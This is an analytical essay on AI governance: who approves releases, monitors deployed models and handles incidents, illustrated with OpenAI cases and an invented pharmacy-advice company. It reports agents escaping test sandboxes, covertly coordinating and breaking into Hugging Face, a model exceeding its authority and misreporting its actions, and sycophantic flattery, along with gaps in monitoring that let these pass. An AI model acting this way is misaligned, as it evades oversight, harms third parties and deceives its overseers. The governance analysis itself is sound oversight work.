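OpenAI described what happened in a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The automated tests looked good, and so did trials in which a small share of users received the new version. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression against the favourable results. The company released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

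The post uses "we" throughout and does not name the person who weighed the testers' unease against the user trials, so outsiders cannot tell whether an executive heard the objection and rejected it or whether it never reached one. If an executive rejected it, that was a poor judgement, but if it never reached one, OpenAI had a problem with its reporting lines that a better executive would not have solved.

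The Safety Advisory Group would probably not have caught the problem either, even if it had done its job well, because nobody had asked it to consider flattery. OpenAI had published the new Preparedness Framework ten days earlier, and flattery is not one of its three kinds of dangerous capability. The same revision had moved persuasion, perhaps the nearest subject, out of the framework.

Afterwards, OpenAI changed its safety review so that problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality would formally count as reasons to block a launch, even when they were hard to measure and the user trials looked good. OpenAI also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. These changes give future testers stronger grounds to object, but the post does not identify who may block a launch on these grounds, and a tester who senses a problem still has to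 persuade someone with that power.

### The training pause of August 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

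Eleven days later, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers gathered more evidence about how the models behaved. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that OpenAI had given no date for starting that run.

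If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But OpenAI's announcement does not say who ordered the two-week pause, who put the largest run on hold or who can restart it. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, spoke to reporters about the new rules. They may well have taken part in the decision, but their comments do not prove that they made it.

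It is also unclear how far OpenAI was following its own rules. Its Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Yet OpenAI wrote that it "wanted to take the time necessary", which sounds like a choice, and some training of Astra continued under stricter security. The difference matters because a rule would bind whoever is in charge next time, whereas a voluntary pause would depend on that person choosing to pause again, perhaps with a competitor about to launch. Anthropic addressed voluntary pauses in version 3.1 of its policy, clarifying that it remained free to pause even if the policy did not require it.

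On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In April 2025 the company had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. Instead, it described the new safeguards in a series of posts while it was preparing the release. When a company settles its standard and applies it within a few weeks, it is hard to tell whether it shaped the standard to fit the model, though this does not show that the safeguards were poor.

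On 20 September an agent in training got round its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused for a second time, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The teams were very late if the 30-minute rule covered this alert; otherwise, the rule may be narrower than it first appears.

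### Use inside the company before release

OpenAI did not plan to release the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a review held only at launch would never have examined it. The model was also not being monitored. Constantin reports that Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The April 2025 framework covered important agents that only employees would use, if they were substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capabilities. But these rules depended on someone recognising that a model was dangerous enough to qualify, and in July OpenAI's estimate was wrong. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model will evade oversight.

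OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal use and release. Under the November document, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Internal use is a large step because the model leaves isolation and may gain access to the internet, employees' messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure. Before internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, but 日本時事新聞's summary does not suggest that it always does.

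These earlier reviews may need more independence than the final one. A launch attracts lawyers, customers and journalists, who might ask awkward questions. The people who want to use a new model internally are mostly the researchers and engineers who built it, and few others know it exists. At Larkfield, an engineer could connect a new version of Tern to the company's own systems without anyone thinking of it as a release.

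A decision to allow internal use also has to be reversible. In a post about models that work on long tasks, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new model after a series of incidents revealed problems that the first approval had evidently missed. It turned the failures into tests and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions. It found that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use.

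OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues for even earlier checks, with companies required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework. More checks will slow research, including research on safety. When OpenAI moved its work to more secure systems in August, it prioritised safety and alignment work, which seems a sensible way to limit the delay.

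### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope of its authority and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

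Exceeding instructions and misreporting what was done are worse in combination, because the people supervising the model may not find out. Neither fault is one of the three kinds of capability that the Preparedness Framework tracks most closely. The rule that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o episode fits them better, because it made deception a reason to block a launch. But OpenAI does not seem to have published the score needed to pass or confirmed that it applied this rule, so we can't conclude that the rule worked.

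It is also unclear who made the decision. Under the framework, the head of safety helps oversee the process, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Jain may have been the designee, or she may have announced a decision that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had made on the advisory group's recommendation. The company's leaders may also have agreed without needing to be persuaded. If Jain can stop a launch herself, the safety team has real power. If she persuaded Altman this time, she may have to do so again for the next model, and a future head of safety may be less persuasive.

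OpenAI released GPT-4o after favourable user trials outweighed testers' vague unease. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when safety staff could cite two measured declines. That decision came two months after a serious security breach, when the company was under pressure to look careful. It is good evidence that OpenAI can refuse a launch, but weaker evidence of what the company would do without that pressure.

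### Separating release decisions from commercial duties

The main argument for separating testing from the release decision is that evidence about a new model is often ambiguous, and people responsible for a launch have a reason to interpret it favourably, even if they are honest. At OpenAI in April 2025, a measure of what users liked supported release, but it was poor at detecting a defect that users enjoy. Someone with no stake in the launch might have given more weight to the testers.

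Separating these roles also makes dissent easier to see. If Larkfield's head of product weighs the evidence and decides alone, an objection may be only a remark in a meeting. Requiring a written recommendation from the head of testing first means there is a record if the head of product goes against it. Bovens's forum, the person or body that asks the questions, can then ask about that specific disagreement.

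The usual objection is delay, and OpenAI evidently had it in mind when it denied its advisory group the power to filibuster. Delay can harm people outside the company as well as the company's sales. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that when OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities, it acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate work on defending computer systems. A safety group that is held responsible only for accidents has little reason to consider such losses.

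A harder problem is that advisers do not answer for the whole result. If they approve a model that later causes harm, people will blame them, but hardly anyone will blame them for a useful model that was never released. They may therefore object too often, and executives may learn to discount their advice. Giving them the final decision would make them take both kinds of error more seriously, but they would then be responsible for the risk and need someone else to challenge them.

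It seems best to leave the decision with an executive who is accountable for the whole result, but to make it hard to overrule the advisers quietly. OpenAI already has most of what it would need. It records the advisory group's reasoning and writes a justification for the remaining risk, and its board can reverse a release. These safeguards would be considerably stronger if the board appointed the group's members, so that they did not depend on the person they advise, and if the chief executive had to send the board written reasons before releasing a model against the group's advice. Under the present framework, the board's committee can review such a decision, but nothing guarantees that it will hear of the disagreement in time.

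Delay is easier to deal with than dependence. Larkfield could give its head of testing the right to hold a release for two working days, after which the chief executive must decide and sign. Two days is enough time to rerun a few hundred conversations with Tern, and the limit would keep the hold from becoming a permanent veto. Under this rule, the chief executive would also have learned about the four bad conversations before launch.

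In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Reassigning duties within the company would not answer this objection, since the board and the chief executive are both part of it. But an outside decision-maker would still depend heavily on the company's tests and reports. Unless outsiders ran the tests themselves, an omission from a Capabilities Report could mislead them as easily as it could mislead a chief executive.

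## Who watches a system after release

Tests before release cover the conversations that testers think of, but customers soon have others. In post-market monitoring, the provider collects and reviews evidence about a system once people are using it. (Public authorities carry out market surveillance, which is separate.) Someone has to gather the signals, sort them, decide which ones need action, restrict or withdraw the system if necessary, and report the findings to the people who assessed the risk. At Larkfield, the invented company whose model Tern answers questions about medicines, the process failed when staff sorted 31 complaints about wrong doses under "answer quality".

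For some risks, monitoring is the main safeguard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 suggests that monitoring may address harmful manipulation, such as a campaign to interfere in an election, better than testing the model before release. In such cases, the monitoring team has no earlier check to rely on. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 companies they studied scored 10% or less on monitoring for new risks.

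### Where warnings come from

OpenAI's framework lists several sources of information about a released system: automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, reporting forms, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that covers the most capable general-purpose models, adds others, including anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. A company that signs the Code must consider these methods but need not use them all.

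Every source misses some problems. Automated detectors mostly find what their builders thought to look for. Customers complain about answers that seem wrong, but someone who believes Tern's answer that a dangerous dose is safe has no reason to complain.

Outside researchers can look for problems that neither group would notice. Under the Code, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The researchers can therefore publish a warning that the company's own staff ignore.

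Deployers see what happens to the people a system affects. Larkfield knows how Tern performed in tests and can compare complaints from all its customers, but the pharmacy chain knows what its staff told a caller and may learn that the caller ended up in hospital. If Larkfield has promised not to read the chain's conversations, as it may have, it depends heavily on what the chain reports.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act addresses this split for high-risk systems by requiring deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must also suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. How useful this monitoring is depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If Larkfield's manual covers reporting outages but not wrong doses, the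 pharmacy can follow it carefully without reporting anything useful.

### The monitoring plan under Article 72

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risk. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

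The European Commission was originally supposed to issue a binding template listing what each monitoring plan must contain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed this. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission must now issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and providers still need both a monitoring system and a plan. Providers will have more freedom to fit the plan to the product, but they will also find it easier to write one that describes the data in detail and leaves out who reads that data.

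The starting date for the monitoring duty is not entirely clear. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. However, Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring duty as applying to some of those products since 2 August 2026. The discrepancy seems to arise because the amendment postponed the chapter containing the main requirements, but Article 72 is in a different chapter. Companies that make such products would be safer having a monitoring plan now.

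### Two thousand flags a day

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of possible violence in ChatGPT. Automated tools flag a conversation or account, and a trained reviewer reads it in context, so the process depends on reviewers having time to read the flags. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

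Suppose Tern becomes popular and handles 2 million conversations a day. Larkfield's detector flags 0.1% of them, or 2,000, and 5% of those, or 100, are dangerous. The reviewers can read 400 flagged conversations a day.

If the reviewers pick flags at random, they find 20 of the dangerous conversations each day and leave 80 unread. The backlog grows by 1,600 flags a day and reaches 48,000 after 30 days, including about 2,400 real cases. Reading the flags in order of arrival doesn't help much, because on the 30th day the reviewers would be reading flags from the sixth day, too late to help someone who was about to take an overdose.

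Larkfield has other choices. Suppose the detector gives each flag a score, and the 400 highest-scoring flags include 60 of the 100 real cases.

| Choice | Flags read a day | Real cases found | Real cases missed | Backlog after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read flags at random | 400 | 20 | 80 | 48,000 |
| Read the highest scores first | 400 | 60 | 40 | 48,000 |
| Raise the threshold so that only 400 are flagged | 400 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
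| Hire enough reviewers to read every flag | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the highest scores first and raising the threshold both find the same 60 dangerous conversations a day and miss the same 40. But with the higher threshold, the head of monitoring can truthfully tell the executives that her team has cleared its queue. If Larkfield keeps the low-scoring flags, it can measure what it misses. Her team could spend 40 of its 400 daily readings on a random sample of the other flags. The sample would turn up about one real case a day, enough after a month for a rough estimate of the total. Overall, the team would find at most about five fewer real cases each day.

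Even the last row of the table is too optimistic, because it counts only conversations that the detector flags. If the detector catches four out of five dangerous conversations, another 25 a day never reach the queue.

If each reviewer reads 80 flags a day, Larkfield has five reviewers and needs 25 to read every flag. An engineer can raise the threshold in an afternoon, and a finance manager can refuse to hire the other 20 reviewers. Together, they can cause Larkfield to miss 40 dangerous conversations a day without either of them having decided that it should. One person should be responsible for both the threshold and the reviewing budget, and should sign a statement of how many cases the company expects to miss. The head of monitoring is the obvious choice, provided she can raise staff shortages with the chief executive. The Code gives her some support because it requires a signatory's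 management to oversee whether people with risk duties have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the main American clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the same six months, or about 63,000 a day. These figures measure different things, so they can't show which company is more careful. Neither includes an estimate of the dangerous users the company missed. Anthropic does at least name its Safeguards Team as the team that designs the detectors and enforces the rules.

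### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should alert the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police because it had found no "credible and imminent planning".

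It is still unclear who made the second decision. The Wall Street Journal first reported the internal debate, and other outlets describe it differently. Fortune (2026) reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and decided against it. The Decoder attributes the decision to management, and The Next Web (2026) reports that employees recommended a referral and were overruled.

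Thirty complaints filed against OpenAI in September make a more specific allegation, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the police. The global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, allegedly overruled the investigators, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, allegedly ratified the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that Lehane was involved and said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. The statements Bond quotes do not identify who made the decision.

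These accounts imply different faults. If the reviewers decided, they may have correctly applied a rule that was too strict, and loosening the rule would correct that. It would not correct the faults in the other two accounts. If managers overruled the reviewers, the decision passed to people who had probably read less of the evidence. If public relations staff were involved, the people deciding also had an interest in avoiding publicity.

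There were reasons for a strict rule, since a referral exposes private conversations and can send police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. If Larkfield referred every flag, 95% of its referrals would be mistaken. A stricter threshold reduces these intrusions but increases the number of missed attacks, and the person who sets it should have to justify both effects.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it were discovered today. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, periodic reviews of the detectors' thresholds and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account,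 which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

In her letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The company may have loosened the rule before the attack. If it did, rechecking accounts it had already banned for violence might have led it to report this one to the police in time. Larkfield could add that step to its monitoring plan, so that whenever it lowers a threshold, someone has a month to apply the new one to closed cases.

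The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the publication of the shooter's chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs will be out soon and should show how obvious the danger was, but only OpenAI's internal records are likely to show who decided not to call the police.

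### From the launch team to the monitoring team

Banning a user does not change the system, so when the system itself is at fault, the monitoring team needs to know what the launch team found, and someone needs the power to restrict the product.

Like OpenAI's framework, the Code requires a company to record, before release, the conditions that would invalidate its case for the model's safety. This list can also serve as a handover document between the two teams. Larkfield's head of product might require that the filter work and that fewer than five customers a week report a wrong dose. Each condition needs a named person to watch it. The monitoring team should see the list before launch, because it may be unable to measure some of the conditions. With a weekly limit, the 31 complaints would have counted as a breach of the terms of release, regardless of their label.

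The European Commission's chapter requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risk is no longer acceptable or soon won't be. It does not specify which employee gives the order. OpenAI's framework mentions "response teams" that contain incidents, but does not name anyone who may withdraw a model either.

This is a serious gap because monitoring often reveals a slow trend, with no particular day on which someone has to act. At Larkfield, the decision would normally be made by the head of product, who approved the release. Restricting Tern would mean losing sales and admitting that her approval no longer held. Larkfield could instead let the head of monitoring, who has less to lose by acting, switch off Tern's answers about doses for up to seven days, and give her team access to the switch. By the end of that week, the head of product would have to fix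 the fault, withdraw the feature or restore it with written reasons.

Like advisers before a launch, she might be too cautious. The pharmacy's night-time advice line would then lose a service that usually works, and some callers might get no advice at all. The seven-day limit reduces this harm, and recording how often her restrictions turn out to be justified would also help.

The Code favours a similar separation among senior executives. A signatory can meet its rules on responsibility by, for example, giving risk assessment to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, would probably not find this sufficient, because that executive would still work for a company with sales targets. He complained to Bond that the people who examine safety systems also profit from them, and he wants an independent authority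 with legal powers.

### When findings reopen the risk assessment

Monitoring can also show that the original assessment was wrong. Signatories to the Code describe that assessment in a Model Report, which they give to the EU's AI Office before release. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The European Commission gives several examples:

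- One of the conditions written down before release has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

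OpenAI's framework adopts the same general test for models covered by the EU AI Act. Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a riskier use or integration, and a serious incident. It does not mention near misses, though companies can often learn from them before a problem causes harm. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risks have changed, to find out whether it needs more safeguards or a new report.

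The Code also requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update only if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether an update is needed, and lists nearly the same exceptions.

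The Code's first exception to the six-monthly update applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have all stayed the same, while OpenAI's applies if its capabilities "have not materially changed". The difference could matter after a change like the one in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter its users, which altered the model's tendencies far more than its abilities. OpenAI could apparently skip the six-monthly update after such a change under its own wording, but not under the Code's first exception. The published framework only summarises the one that OpenAI prepared for the Code, so the full version may be stricter.

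Frequent releases weaken the six-monthly check in both texts. Once a company has released a few better models, an older one may no longer be among its most capable, even if millions of people still use it. It would then get a new report only if someone noticed a reason for one. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports have an advantage here because they cover all the company's deployed models together.

Much therefore depends on who decides whether there are grounds for an update, but OpenAI's framework doesn't name that person. It identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU and assigns that company's board to oversee systemic risk there. But it doesn't explain how a warning from a reviewer reading flagged conversations would reach the board.

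## Who acts when an incident happens

A company has to decide in advance who has the authority to act during an incident and who can restart the system afterwards. A monitoring team can usually take a few days to work out what a run of complaints means, but an incident leaves less time. When Tern's filter failed at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, Larkfield's engineer had to act before anyone knew the cause, and the people who normally approve such decisions were asleep.

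### From the first alert to the review

Responding to an incident takes eight steps. At each one somebody needs a clear decision right. Larkfield might assign these rights as follows.

| Step | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Could this alert be an incident? | On-call engineer |
| Severity rating | How bad could it become, and how soon? | Duty manager |
| Escalation | Who else must know now? | Any employee, and nobody may block it |
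| Containment | What to switch off or isolate | On-call engineer |
| Notice to those affected | Whom to warn, and what to tell them | Head of monitoring |
| Report to authorities | Whether the law requires a report, and by when | General counsel |
| Restart | Whether the system may run again | Head of product, once the head of testing confirms the fix |
| Review | What went wrong, and who must change it | Chief risk officer |

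Detecting incidents depends partly on luck. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos, a model it was using internally, had gained unauthorised access. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Anthropic found out when one of its researchers, having lunch in a park, received an email from the model. An employee who discovers an incident by chance may have no role in handling it, so every employee needs to know whom to call.

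The severity rating determines who else gets involved and how fast, so it should be based on the harm that could plausibly occur, not just the harm so far. When the alert woke Larkfield's engineer, nobody had yet taken a wrong dose, so the failure would have counted as minor if judged only by the harm so far. If the duty manager had rated it by what could plausibly happen before Monday, it would have received the highest rating.

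Escalation works better when a rule requires it than when it depends on someone's judgement. A junior engineer who has to decide whether a problem is worth waking an executive will also think about how foolish she will look if it isn't. She doesn't have to make that decision if the rule is, for example, that every safety filter failure goes to the duty manager within 15 minutes.

Restarting an AI system should require more senior approval than stopping it. A needless shutdown leaves the pharmacy's callers without advice for a night, but someone can reverse it in the morning. A mistaken restart exposes customers to a danger the company already knows about. Engineers who have worked all night on a fix will also be inclined to believe it works, so someone else should confirm it.

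OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which has procedures for deciding whether an event counts as an incident, rating its severity and notifying the right internal teams. Response teams then investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the damage if necessary. Afterwards they work on longer-term fixes and hold a retrospective "if needed". OpenAI also checks whether the law requires it to report the event.

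The framework's account of incidents does not specify who makes any of these decisions and does not mention approval to restart. OpenAI has not published the plan itself, which may cover both. The company has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An event that starts with a model misbehaving and ends with a break-in could fall under either plan, and the people following one might not know what those following the other had found.

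### Reporting deadlines and who has to know

Three sets of rules give companies a deadline for reporting incidents to the authorities. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies report incidents involving high-risk systems to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice report incidents involving their most capable general-purpose models to the AI Office. Under California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, large developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

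| Rule | Event | Latest first report | Whose knowledge starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | The provider's or, where applicable, the deployer's |
| Article 73 | Death | 10 days | The same |
| Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory's, once it knows its model was involved |
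| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The developer's, on discovery |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | The developer's, on discovery |

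These are outer limits. Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The first report can be incomplete. Signatories to the Code must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. (Article 73 is in the same chapter of the Act as the monitoring duty, so the same doubt about starting dates applies to it.)

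None of the three specifies which employee has to know. A company learns of an incident only through its staff, who rarely all find out on the same day.

Suppose Article 73 applies to Tern. (If Tern counted as a medical device, Larkfield would mostly report under medical device rules instead.) The customer goes into hospital on day 0. The pharmacy's manager hears about it on day 1 and emails Larkfield's support desk on day 5. The support desk files the email under "answer quality", and Larkfield's head of monitoring opens it on day 12. Larkfield's 15 days to report could run out on day 16, day 20 or day 27, depending on whether they start when the manager, the support desk or the head of monitoring learns of the incident. If the customer had died, the limit would be ten days, and on the strictest reading it would have run out on day 11, the day before the head of monitoring opened the email.

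Larkfield can protect itself by counting from the earliest date and by requiring the pharmacy by contract to report any injury to it within 24 hours. The general counsel then has to receive every such report, including those the support desk thinks are unimportant.

The Code's deadline starts to run only when the signatory learns that its own model was involved, so a company that investigates slowly gets a later deadline than one that investigates at once. Only the separate duty to monitor counteracts this incentive to delay.

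Article 73 also bars a provider, before it informs the authorities, from investigating by altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The on-call engineer can still switch off Tern's medicine answers. But if her colleagues want to rewrite the filter to see why it failed, they should save a copy and tell the authority first.

A company can report an incident on time and still leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff met officials the next day and planned to show them a video of the crash without explaining it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection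 hampered the video and that the staff did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew of it. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators at Cruise. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone. So many people knew about the dragging that each could assume someone else had told the officials, or that the video would show it. Larkfield's general counsel should therefore have to ask the engineers for the worst fact anyone in the company knows about an incident, and sign a statement that each report includes it.

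### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

Cruise's employees had the facts and did not pass them on to regulators. At OpenAI, people inside the company did not get facts they needed in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. In July the models were running as agents in a test of their hacking ability. Most of what is known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report and its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both dated 26 August.

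Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent breaking the rules of its environment by exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet. OpenAI has not identified the team or disclosed whom the team told.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and saw that the agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Finding the source may have reassured staff when it should have worried them, because suspicious activity looks normal in a test of hacking. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else had the final decision, but OpenAI does not identify that person. If nobody else was responsible for deciding, the run continued by default.

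The internal service broke down late on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. The next day, responders investigated and found a much more serious problem: agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, preserved the evidence, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July.

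The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. The May team had seen such messages almost six weeks earlier, and the 27 June responders had seen them only eight days before. The second lapse is harder to explain, because those responders were part of OpenAI's incident response. Either they did not write down what they had found, or nobody looked it up before approving the restart.

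If the person approving the restart had known that history, they might have asked why the agents kept getting out and whether the agents would find another way. The known hole had been closed, which was the natural thing to check without that history. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, gaining control of some of its servers and copying four private code repositories.

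Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not notice the attack. Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who had attacked it and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's responders to look at the tests again. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that two of them matched credentials its attacker had taken. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement a day later. Once it had connected its tests to the attack, OpenAI gave notice far more promptly and candidly than Cruise had.

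Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI began halting the tests soon after the alert of 19 July and the next day blocked them from running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, but it does not explain what was still running by then. On 29 July it found and shut down one more copy, which had been doing little work. A company can stop every copy of a model only if it knows where all the copies are. Larkfield's duty manager might authorise a complete shutdown of Tern and learn days later that a copy was still answering questions for a customer on an old contract.

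OpenAI may also have responded less urgently because such incidents were familiar. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch the holes. If escapes were routine and ended with a patch, patching the hole and resuming the test two days later would have been the usual procedure. The employee also said that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

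### The four changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI accepts that its organisation was partly at fault, though its two accounts differ slightly on how much. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should" have. The blog post also acknowledges that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

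The company is adding four things to its incident response plan, and each corresponds fairly closely to one of the failures before the breach.

Severity triggers will define which behaviour staff must escalate and what response each level requires. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. If such a trigger had been in place on 27 June, the on-call staff would not have had to decide for themselves whether it mattered that agents were leaving each other messages.

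An escalation protocol will cover what happens after an automated monitor or an employee notices misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. With such a protocol, the team that saw the agent in late May would have had somewhere to report what it saw.

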